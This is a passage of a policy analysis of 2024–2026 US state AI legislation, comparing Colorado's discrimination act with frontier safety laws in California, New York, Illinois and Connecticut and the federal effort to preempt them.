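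The Colorado suit has nevertheless delayed enforcement. On April 27 the judge accepted an agreement between the parties and ordered Weiser not to begin enforcement or even an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law during the case. Weiser also cannot pursue violations that occur before that date. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to file the request, and by mid-November it had not filed.

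The judge's order also covers any replacement that Colorado passed in the same session, including the act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May. As worded, the order is not limited to violations by xAI. Unless the judge changes it or the parties move quickly, the new duties could begin in January 2027 without the attorney general being able to enforce them.

The broadband threat has likewise brought no formal penalty but has had some effect. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for connecting homes and businesses. States will spend about half on building networks. Trump's order concerns the other half, the "non-deployment" money, which states had hoped to spend on services such as telehealth and helping people get online.

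Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for naming the states that could not have the money, having said days earlier that it needed more time, so state officials and legislators had to guess which laws would count as onerous. Brooke Donilon, chief of staff at the Commerce agency that runs the program, said it was looking at "a handful of states" and at laws that directly affect the development and success of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). House Democrats replied that withholding the money over AI laws would be illegal.

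In April, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the only safe choice for states was to make no AI policy at all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not define "onerous" but answered that they should work together on best practices to avoid a patchwork, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026).

By September 29, Commerce had still not issued the notice about AI laws or the guidance on how states could use the broadband money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The delay, which was holding up as much as $21 billion, affects states with no AI laws just as it affects California, so it is not yet a penalty for regulating AI. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted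 its award in November, and that the conditions it disputed concerned net neutrality and the duty of phone companies to serve everyone.

The threat alone changed what some legislators did. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that Missouri senators warned Joe Nicola, a Republican colleague, that his AI bill could cost the state $900 million. The bill would have ensured that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI. The article also reports that Louisiana representatives said they had dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills. Missouri and Louisiana are Republican states, and Nicola's bill had nothing to do with diversity.

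### The case that consumer laws were the cause

The timing supports the view that consumer AI laws caused the federal campaign. Congress first tried to freeze state AI laws when Colorado had a broad consumer law and no state had a frontier law. Supporters of the freeze cited the number of state bills, almost none of which concerned frontier models.

Colorado's act also gave the campaign an example that Republicans already cared about. A dispute about whether developers should report safety incidents within 15 days would interest few voters, but a claim that a Democratic state is forcing computers to lie about race fits Trump's years-long fight over diversity programs. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, urged Congress to treat child safety and transparency as protections and to separate them from "Colorado-style ideological mandates." If the institute counts frontier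 reporting as transparency, even some of Trump's allies objected to Colorado's law but could have accepted California's.

The legal record supports the same conclusion. The executive order, the Justice Department's complaint and the FTC's proposal all cite Colorado's AI law, and the last two depend on its being a discrimination law. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also presumed in a commentary that the Commerce Department would put the law on its list.

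But people who want to override every state law will naturally talk about the one that is easiest to attack. Colorado's law would therefore be prominent whether it started the campaign or the campaign's leaders had other reasons and picked it to sell the campaign. The leaked draft is some evidence for the second possibility, because it named California's frontier law before someone took the reference out.

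Colorado's law is also only one consumer law. Trump's advisers promised to leave child-safety laws alone, which are among the most common consumer AI laws states now pass. At most, the record supports blaming laws against algorithmic discrimination for the federal campaign, particularly Colorado's exemption for diversity.

### Utah's bill and the fight against frontier laws

Utah's HB 286 is the best test because its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican and the bill had no rules on discrimination. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue were nearly the same as SB 53's. Developers above both would have had to publish a public safety plan, and a child-protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

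On February 12, 2026, the White House's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Republican Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., calling the measure "an unfixable bill." The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast, which relies on The Next Web's report of the letter.

The word "unfixable" suggests that the White House was not looking for an amendment. The bill combined frontier rules with protections for children, two months after Trump had told his advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of their proposal. It could not have forced a model to produce false answers about race, so the White House opposed it for some reason other than consumer discrimination law.

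The published quotations do not give the reason, though, and other things can kill a bill late in a session. The letter does show that the administration was willing to use its political influence against a Republican's frontier AI bill. Voters apparently did not mind that Fiefia had gone against the White House. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. That month he also joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws that House Republicans were considering.

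In February 2026 two Republican representatives, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce to put both Colorado's act and a frontier law, New York's RAISE Act, on its list. They argued that RAISE would make New York a "de facto national regulator," according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). That complaint would apply to any frontier law in a large state, because it is about who governs a national industry.

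All this happened in 2026, when the administration already had a task force and a policy against state AI laws. A defender of the consumer-law explanation can therefore answer that the administration might have opposed HB 286 because of a campaign that Colorado's law had started. Testing whether frontier laws could have started such a campaign requires earlier evidence.

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a frontier bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Nearly a year before the Senate voted on the moratorium, OpenAI argued against the bill on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the developer Anthropic of spreading fear to win favorable regulation and blamed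 it for the rush of state bills. Anthropic had just supported SB 53. Sacks's complaint was about people worried about AI safety, and Trump's order made him one of the officials in charge of choosing which laws to attack.

### What would have happened without consumer laws?

Some federal campaign against state AI laws would probably have happened even without the consumer laws. Frontier developers wanted one federal rule before any state had passed a frontier law, and the White House objected to Utah's bill even though it involved no dispute over discrimination. Once California and New York passed frontier laws in late 2025, developers and their allies in Washington would have had a reason to ask Congress to override them.

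Without state consumer AI bills, the federal campaign would probably have been narrower and might have started later. Employers, insurers and small businesses have little reason to lobby against rules for companies that train the largest models. The campaign's supporters could not have claimed that states were considering more than 1,000 AI laws, and a ten-year freeze on all of them would have been hard to justify. They would more likely have asked for a federal rule for frontier developers that displaced the state ones, roughly what the FRONTIER Act's sponsors first proposed in 2026.

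Without Colorado's act, the Justice Department would have had no equal-protection case, and the FTC would have had no state law to accuse of distorting AI answers. Trump could still have threatened to withhold broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission could still have considered a national reporting standard. Those two tools are more dangerous to frontier laws. The act therefore seems to have affected how the administration fought state AI laws more than whether it would fight frontier laws.

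Consumer laws may also have made the campaign easier to defeat. Blackburn's objections in July 2025 were about children and artists. If the moratorium had covered only frontier developers, she would have had less reason to lead the opposition, and senators who cared little about catastrophic risk would have had less reason to follow her. The moratorium's defeat left California free to enact SB 53 less than three months later.

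All of this is a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, and the weakest part concerns timing. Without Colorado's law, Trump might have shown much less interest in state AI laws, and developers might have needed years to win over Congress. It is less likely that a milder Colorado law in 2024 would have prevented the campaign. The state replaced the act's discrimination duties with notice requirements in May 2026, yet seven weeks later the FTC was still using the act as its example.

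## Do fights over consumer AI bills use up support that frontier safety bills need?

Consumer AI bills could also hurt frontier bills within the same state, regardless of federal action. On this view, two years of fighting over hiring software would leave less floor time, goodwill from the governor and advocacy money for a bill about catastrophic risk.

To prove that a consumer bill used up support a frontier bill needed, one would have to show that a legislative leader or governor held back from the frontier bill because of the consumer bill, and that the frontier bill otherwise had a real chance of becoming law. If the governor would have vetoed it anyway, the consumer bill didn't change the outcome.

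### Eight states compared

California, New York and Illinois have full frontier laws, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The other five states in the table have fought over at least one kind of AI bill without passing a full frontier law.

| State | Governor's party | Consumer AI laws and bills | Frontier AI laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Package of 17 AI laws, 2024; SB 243 on chatbots, October 2025 | SB 1047 vetoed September 2024; SB 53 signed September 2025 |
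| New York | Democratic | S 1169 on algorithmic discrimination passed the Senate, 2026 | RAISE Act passed June 2025, signed December 2025 |
| Illinois | Democratic | Rules on hiring software and AI therapy, in law by 2025 | SB 315 signed July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Broad bills failed 2024 and 2025; SB 5 signed May 2026 | Whistleblower section of SB 5 |
| Colorado | Democratic | SB 24-205 signed 2024, delayed 2025, replaced May 2026 | HB25-1212 on whistleblowers failed May 2025 |
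| Virginia | Republican until 2026 | HB 2094 vetoed March 2025 | None enacted; 2026 study of outside verification |
| Texas | Republican | HB 1709 failed 2025; narrower law passed 2025 | None enacted |
| Utah | Republican | SB 226 on disclosure, March 2025 | HB 286 failed 2026 |

At first the table seems to support the claim. Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas each fought over a broad bill on high-risk uses of AI, and none of them has a full frontier law, while three of the other four states do. If the three frontier laws were distributed at random among the eight states, all three would fall outside the first group only about 7% of the time (4 of 56 combinations).

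That figure depends on how one sorts the states. New York's Senate also passed a Colorado-style bill, and counting New York in the first group raises the chance of a pattern at least this lopsided to 16 in 56, or 29%. California's privacy regulator has adopted broad rules on automated decisions, and if California is counted there too, the chance rises to 64%, which leaves no pattern to explain.

If consumer and frontier AI bills competed for support in New York, the frontier bill came out ahead. S 1169, the consumer bill, would ban algorithmic discrimination and require independent audits of high-risk systems. Legislators considered it in the same two-year session as the RAISE Act, the frontier bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of RAISE, closer to California's SB 53, in December 2025. According to Engine, the Senate did not send S 1169 to the Assembly until June 2026.

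### Colorado's two years of renegotiation

Colorado is the strongest evidence for the claim. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 discrimination act despite his concern about its impact on "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements" (Kiowa County Press, 2025). The governor, the act's sponsors and the technology industry then spent two years renegotiating a law that had not taken effect.

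In late April 2025 the act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill to amend it. A Senate committee set the bill aside a week later, and Rodriguez reportedly killed it himself (National Law Review, 2025). House members then tried to attach a delay of the act's implementation to another bill. Two Democrats, Brianna Titone and Yara Zokaie, kept offering amendments until midnight, when both the delay and the bill carrying it failed (The Sum & Substance, *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*).

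Polis called a special session that August, partly to deal with the law. The sponsors announced a deal, but companies and public bodies objected to its liability clause. After five days the sponsors agreed only to postpone the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. The new start date was June 30, 2026.

Meanwhile, Polis convened a policy group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The 2026 replacement closely resembled the group's draft, Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) reports. Legislators introduced it on May 1, and within eight days the Senate had passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, and said that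 with the 2024 act he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Meanwhile, Colorado had a narrow frontier bill. HB25-1212 would have protected workers who warned the authorities about public-safety risks at companies that train foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Workers who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, lost pay and punitive damages. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican, sponsored the bill. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 7 to 3 on March 4, 2025, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The House then repeatedly postponed the floor vote, and on May 5 it put the bill off until May 9, two days after the session ended.

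The two fights overlapped, since the Senate committee shelved Rodriguez's amendment bill on the same day, May 5. But his bill was only a week old, and HB25-1212 had been waiting for a floor vote since early March, so a shortage of floor time in the last week cannot explain the first seven weeks of delay. Negotiations over the 2024 act continued throughout the session, though, and may have occupied the few legislators who knew the subject well.

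Governor Polis's opposition is a simpler explanation. An official in his administration told legislators that Polis worried the bill would push AI development and well-paid workers into states with lighter rules, according to The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*. Cost was not the obstacle, since Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025) estimated that the bill would need no new money or employees.

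A supporter of the claim could reply that Polis objected because of the 2024 act. On this view, companies had complained ever since he let Colorado go first on AI, and he did not want to go first again. This is plausible, but he had voiced the same worry about driving away industry when he signed the 2024 act. *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) notes that he also supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws. He might therefore have opposed the whistleblower bill even if Colorado had never regulated hiring software.

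Colorado legislators do not seem to have had a frontier bill before them in 2026. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), the legislature's official summary, lists none, although it covers failed bills on data centers and license-plate readers. Legislators did pass bills on chatbots that talk to minors, health insurers' use of AI, and AI psychotherapy. Perhaps advocates of a frontier law were worn out by then. They may also have learned from the failure of HB25-1212 that Polis would not help them, or been discouraged when the White House opposed Utah's HB 286 that February.

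### Connecticut's third attempt

In Connecticut, legislators put consumer and frontier provisions in the same bill. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, is the main author of Connecticut's AI legislation. His first AI bill, which covered the state government's use of AI, became law in 2023. The next year he proposed broad rules similar to Colorado's, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. The bill died in May 2024, on the same day Colorado's House advanced its own version, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

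In 2025 Maroney got another broad bill, SB 2, through the Senate, but another veto threat stopped it. House Republican leader Vin Candelora argued against the bill by saying that the laws in California and Colorado "aren't getting off the ground," according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Colorado's difficulties therefore made it harder for another state to regulate AI, though the bill they hurt was another consumer bill. Candelora also cited California, whose governor had just vetoed a frontier bill, so opponents could use failures of either kind.

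In 2026 Maroney instead wrote rules for particular uses of AI, mostly avoiding the new duties for Connecticut businesses in general that had caused the earlier bills to fail. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that SB 5 as enacted does not address algorithmic discrimination and requires disclosure about hiring software but no risk assessments. It does, however, amend the state's human-rights law so that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software.

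Maroney told CT Mirror (2026) that he folded several bills into SB 5 because the session was running out. He also included parts of two bills that Lamont supported, one on young people's use of social media and chatbots and one on a program for testing new AI products under lighter rules. The Senate passed SB 5 32 to 4 in April. The House approved it 131 to 17 on May 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026), and Lamont signed it later that month.

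The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) puts its frontier provisions in one of its 39 sections and uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers above the computing threshold may not punish employees who reasonably report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Developers above both thresholds must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027 and show the reports to their directors at least every quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses.

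This is much less than California requires. Connecticut's attorney general can seek a court order and a penalty of at most $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of the maximum under SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut adopted the vocabulary of the California and New York laws but not their requirements for published safety plans or incident reports. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a model that evades its developer's control, which SB 53 includes.

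Still, the shortage of time seems to have helped the frontier provisions. They were in the same bill as child-safety rules that the governor wanted, and a separate bill would have needed its own debate in the last weeks of the session. Some Republicans complained that the combined bill was too large to understand. Senator Rob Sampson said he had only just received it and that it was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours. Legislators may not examine frontier rules closely when they pass them this way.

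The broad consumer bills may nonetheless have delayed Connecticut's whistleblower rule for frontier developers by a year or two. Lamont objected to burdens on business in his state, and a rule covering only a handful of very large developers imposes few of those. He might have signed one in 2025 if Maroney had offered it alone. But no state had a frontier law before September 2025, so Maroney would have had to write the rule without the model he later borrowed from.

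Maroney still supported frontier safety legislation after the long fight. On July 8, 2026, about six weeks after the signing, he and the two top Democrats in the state Senate praised Illinois's new frontier law and asked Connecticut's 2027 legislature to adopt stricter safety requirements for developers, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026). A press release takes far less effort than a bill, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that consumer fights leave legislators unwilling to pursue frontier bills.

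### California's veto and signing

California provides the clearest evidence that a governor can use consumer bills as a reason to reject a frontier bill. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first state or federal bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) in *The State of State AI Law*, it was so contentious because it would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and made cloud-computing companies monitor customers who trained AI. In the same session, legislators passed 17 other AI bills that became law, according to Cooper and colleagues.

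Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he contrasted the bill with the "several thoughtful proposals" that legislators had sent him on "current, rapidly evolving risks," including deepfakes, threats to online privacy and workplace disruption. Those other bills let him reject SB 1047 without looking like an opponent of regulation.

Newsom also used ideas from consumer regulation to argue against SB 1047, a frontier bill. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A law like Colorado's also starts from what a system decides and about whom. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports his warning that a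 law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

But exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the feature he had criticized. It covers companies based on computing power and revenue, whether or not their models make decisions about loans or jobs. If that objection had been decisive in 2024, it should have led him to veto SB 53 too. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability rules, shutdown requirement and monitoring of cloud customers, and relied mainly on transparency. Newsom had also announced when he vetoed SB 1047 that he was recruiting experts to advise the state, so he had already committed himself to some action before SB 53 reached him.

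In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier bill, along with at least seven other AI laws that put duties on companies, including SB 243 on companion chatbots. These decisions do not suggest that he would accept only one kind of AI law. He also vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, a bill on minors' use of chatbots. In 2024 he had signed consumer bills but vetoed that year's frontier bill. Both vetoed bills made heavier demands on companies than the comparable bills he signed.

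That explanation also fits several other states. Lamont refused two broad consumer bills and signed a narrow one. Polis spent two years trying to soften a strict act and then called its milder successor "a model for the rest of the country," according to ColoradoBiz (2026). Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the broad HB 2094, and Texas passed a narrower law after HB 1709 failed. Legislators sent Hochul a RAISE Act that would have barred the release of some dangerous models, and she got a milder version.

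A bill's severity generally predicts whether it passes better than competition from another AI bill does, but there are exceptions. Utah's HB 286 failed even though it was about as mild as SB 53, and Illinois passed a frontier law that adds outside audits, making it stricter than California's.

### Do consumer bills draw fire away from frontier bills?

Consumer bills might instead protect frontier bills. Lobbyists fighting an anti-discrimination bill have less time to fight a safety bill, and a modest frontier bill may look reasonable beside an ambitious consumer one.

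The first of these effects is hard to find. Many opponents of consumer bills would never have opposed a frontier bill. Public bodies, for example, helped to defeat Colorado's August 2025 deal, but no frontier law would bind them because they do not train large models. The biggest technology companies have a stake in both kinds of law, but they have the resources to oppose both at once. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024 while California legislators were also working on the 17 bills that became law. According to FastDemocracy's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a lobbyist for the Colorado Competitive Council registered against HB25-1212 a week after its introduction. Business groups were also seeking changes to the 2024 act at the time.

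There is a little more evidence for the second effect. Dean Ball preferred the frontier laws to the new limits on AI therapy, which fits this effect, but he credited the frontier laws' drafting, and legislators could have drafted them well without any consumer bills for comparison. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, but by then it faced similar frontier laws in two larger states, which explain its support at least as well as consumer bills do.

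### Party, industry and calendar

Party control complicates the comparison. Democratic governors signed all three full frontier laws, while Republicans governed Texas, Utah and, until 2026, Virginia. Those three states might have gone without frontier laws even if nobody had proposed a consumer bill. The useful comparisons with California, New York and Illinois are therefore Colorado and Connecticut, whose governors were both wary of AI regulation in general.

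A state's relationship with the AI industry also affects whether AI bills pass. Polis feared that developers would take jobs elsewhere. California already has the leading companies and a market they cannot give up, so its governor can regulate with less fear that they will leave. In a smaller state, fear of losing developers could block both consumer and frontier safety bills, and an observer who ignored it might wrongly blame one bill for the failure of the other.

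Session length may determine whether consumer and frontier safety bills compete at all. Colorado and Connecticut have to finish by early May in some years, and in both states AI bills have failed in the last days of the session. California's legislature works through the summer. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by June 2025, and Governor Hochul then had until the end of December to negotiate changes. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Consumer bills are therefore more likely to crowd out frontier safety bills in states with short sessions, although Connecticut dealt with the lack of time by combining bills.

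The eight states are also not a random sample. They were included because something notable happened there, and most states that passed neither kind of law are missing. Even if every state were sorted correctly, we could not measure from the table how much a consumer fight reduces the chance of a frontier law. Case histories could prove that this sometimes happens if a legislative leader or governor had said so, or if a vote showed a trade. Newsom's veto message comes closest to such evidence, but his decision a year later weakens it. Consumer fights could also use up support in ways that bill histories don't record, such as when an advocacy group privately decides it lacks the resources for a frontier campaign.

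The 2027 sessions will provide better comparisons. Democrats won six more governorships in November 2026 and will hold 30, and they gained full control of six more states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More states will then have the same party in charge but different histories of fighting over consumer AI. Colorado will also have a new governor after Polis leaves office on January 12 (The Center Square, *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*, 2026). If his successor is open to a frontier law but legislators spend the session repairing the notice-based act instead, that would be the first strong example of consumer fights crowding out frontier bills.

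## Which parts of discrimination laws reappear in frontier AI laws?

Consumer AI laws could help frontier laws even where the bills compete for time, because drafters of a frontier law can reuse legal tools from a consumer law. The best source of such tools is Colorado's 2024 discrimination act, SB 24-205, the first broad state law on high-risk uses of AI. Governor Polis signed it sixteen months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The two acts share several tools, including published statements about risk, reports to the state and enforcement by the attorney general alone.

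The drafters of the frontier laws could have copied these features from Colorado or developed similar ones independently. Drafters of both kinds of law could also have used the same older source, such as privacy law, the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or AI companies' own safety policies. The wording and dates mostly suggest older sources, and no part of the three frontier laws clearly came from Colorado.

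### What copying looks like

New York's legislature replaced the text of the RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the new text appears to copy parts of the California law. The two bills define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in almost the same words. The findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) list medicine and then wildfire forecasting among the fields that AI could improve, exactly as California's findings do, although wildfires are a bigger problem in California than in New York. Both bills also praise their own state's "remarkable" universities.

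Illinois's drafters used the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds one core template in all three states, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modeled on the California and New York laws. Newsom called California's act a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

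California's act has no comparable connection to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The closest match is the definition of AI. Both acts describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments." Only California's definition also covers "engineered" systems and mentions their varying autonomy. Both ideas appear in NIST's definition, which LexBlog quotes. The language about inference follows a definition that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, revised in 2023. California's drafters could not have taken the extra words from Colorado's act, so the two states probably drew on the same public definitions.

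The history of SB 53 also suggests that it did not originate in Colorado's law. Its predecessor, SB 1047, was already before California's legislature in February 2024, three months before Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom recruited experts who, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to write those recommendations into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

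At least one legislator, Manny Rutinel, worked on both kinds of legislation. He sponsored Colorado's discrimination act in the House and later HB25-1212, the failed whistleblower bill. Working on the first may have prepared him to write the second, but the discrimination act did not include whistleblower protections.

| Device | Colorado's SB 24-205 | Frontier laws | Likely source of the frontier version |
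|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | Duties for both | Duties for developers only | Colorado's split did not carry over |
| Reasonable care | Binding duty | No duty | Colorado's duty did not carry over |
| Risk program | Must be reasonable in light of NIST or similar standards | Developer writes and follows its own framework | Companies' safety policies |
| Risk assessment | Yearly, for high-risk systems | Before release, and regularly for internal use | Companies' safety policies |
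| Public statement | Summary on website | Full framework, and a report on each new model | Company practice and consumer-protection law |
| Notice to the state | Within 90 days | 72 hours or 15 days, and 24 hours in emergencies | Cybersecurity law and earlier frontier bills |
| Outside audit | Only as a condition of the bank exemption | Illinois only | Earlier frontier bills |
| Size limit | Relief for deployers with under 50 employees | Thresholds for computing power and revenue | Federal AI policy and earlier frontier bills |
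| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general, with narrow exceptions | Common practice in state privacy laws |
| Defense for following a standard | Yes | Only for following an equivalent federal rule | Independent |

### Who owes the duties

Colorado's act required developers to tell deployers about a system's foreseeable uses, known limits and training data, how they had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it. Deployers then used this information to assess the system and inform consumers. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) compared the approach to the EU AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk and gives separate duties to suppliers and deployers.

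Frontier laws have no such chain, and they use "deploy" differently. In Colorado's act, the word means using a system, while in SB 53 it means making a model available to a third party, which is how AI companies use it. Drafters who had started from Colorado's act would probably have kept its meaning. Under SB 53, a developer that uses a new model only inside the company has not deployed it, so California needed separate rules on internal use.

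Discrimination laws and frontier AI laws also cover few of the same products. Colorado's act excluded chatbots that gave information or recommendations and were subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. So a general-purpose chatbot built on a frontier model would usually have fallen outside the act's main duties.

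### From reasonable care to disclosure

The central duty in Colorado's act was for developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company met the act's other requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. The original bill contained both the duty and the presumption.

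None of the three frontier laws contains such a duty. SB 53 mentions "due care" only once, in a finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking it, and New York copied that finding. Findings explain why legislators acted but do not bind companies. A developer therefore seems to comply with SB 53 even if its published framework has weak safeguards, as long as the framework covers the required topics and the developer follows it and describes it honestly. In Colorado, the attorney general could have argued that a company with complete paperwork had still been careless.

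Legislators had tried to impose more on frontier developers. The final version of SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care against critical harms. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to the National Law Review. Neither provision lasted. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so its use in SB 1047 doesn't show that Colorado influenced the bill either.

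Colorado later dropped its duty of care. The state's two years of renegotiation may have discouraged drafters of frontier AI laws from using the standard, but Newsom's veto is enough to explain why SB 53 lacks it. SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so people injured by a frontier model can still try to sue for negligence.

### Risk programs and outside standards

A Colorado deployer also had to write and run a risk-management program that specified principles, processes and staff. The program had to be reasonable in light of an outside framework, which could be NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework at least as strict. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data.

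SB 53 uses standards more loosely. It requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks, but it names no standard and sets no minimum for how much of one they must adopt. New York's version requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

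The frontier AI framework comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Polis signed Colorado's act, and other developers followed. These policies identify dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards when a model acquires them. SB 53 requires a framework that covers the same matters:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities,
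- safeguards based on the results of testing,
- a review before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company,
- security for unreleased model weights.

In one of SB 53's findings, the legislature also credits the major developers with making such frameworks an industry best practice, but says that not all of them publish consistent and sufficient information. The law made this voluntary practice compulsory and, for large developers, added a penalty for violations.

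### Assessments and public statements

Colorado required deployers to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They had to describe the system's purpose, the data it used, any risk of discrimination and what they had done about it, how they measured its performance, and how they monitored it after launch. They had to keep the records for at least three years after they stopped using the system. The public had no general right to see the records, but the attorney general could demand them.

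The rule that lets companies reuse an assessment they made for another law came from privacy law. Virginia's 2021 consumer-privacy act required companies to assess risky uses of personal data and allowed this reuse if the other assessment was comparable in scope and effect. Colorado's AI act has nearly the same clause. It also requires deployers to tell consumers about their existing right, under Colorado's privacy law, to opt out of certain profiling.

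Frontier developers assess catastrophic risk instead of discrimination. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators by the day it releases a model. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Colorado's drafters focused on how a system would affect people, rather than on what a model could do if someone misused it or nobody controlled it, as California's did. The methods are similar only in that a company examines a risk and records what it finds, which was common in environmental and privacy law long before either act.

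Model cards appear in both frontier and discrimination laws. SB 53 lets developers meet their duty to publish a report with a new model through a model card or system card, which companies already publish. Colorado's act names model cards as a way for developers to inform deployers. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, partly so that developers would report how well a model works for different demographic groups. Research on unfair algorithms therefore contributed to frontier law, but through company practice rather than a consumer statute.

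Both kinds of law also make companies describe their risk management on their websites. Colorado's law required a summary of the high-risk systems a company offered or used and how it managed the risk of discrimination. A large frontier developer must publish its whole framework and justify any material change within 30 days. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules work like those for privacy policies, where a company chooses much of what it promises and the government punishes it for breaking the promise. Consumer-protection agencies applied this approach to websites decades before states regulated AI.

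The laws differ in what companies can leave out. Colorado let companies withhold trade secrets and legally protected information, but a deployer that did so had to tell the consumer why. Frontier developers can also redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

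### Notices to the state

Colorado required companies to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination. A developer also had to warn every deployer it knew of, and had to act when its own tests showed that discrimination was reasonably likely to have occurred. Frontier laws contain no equivalent duty to warn the businesses that use a model.

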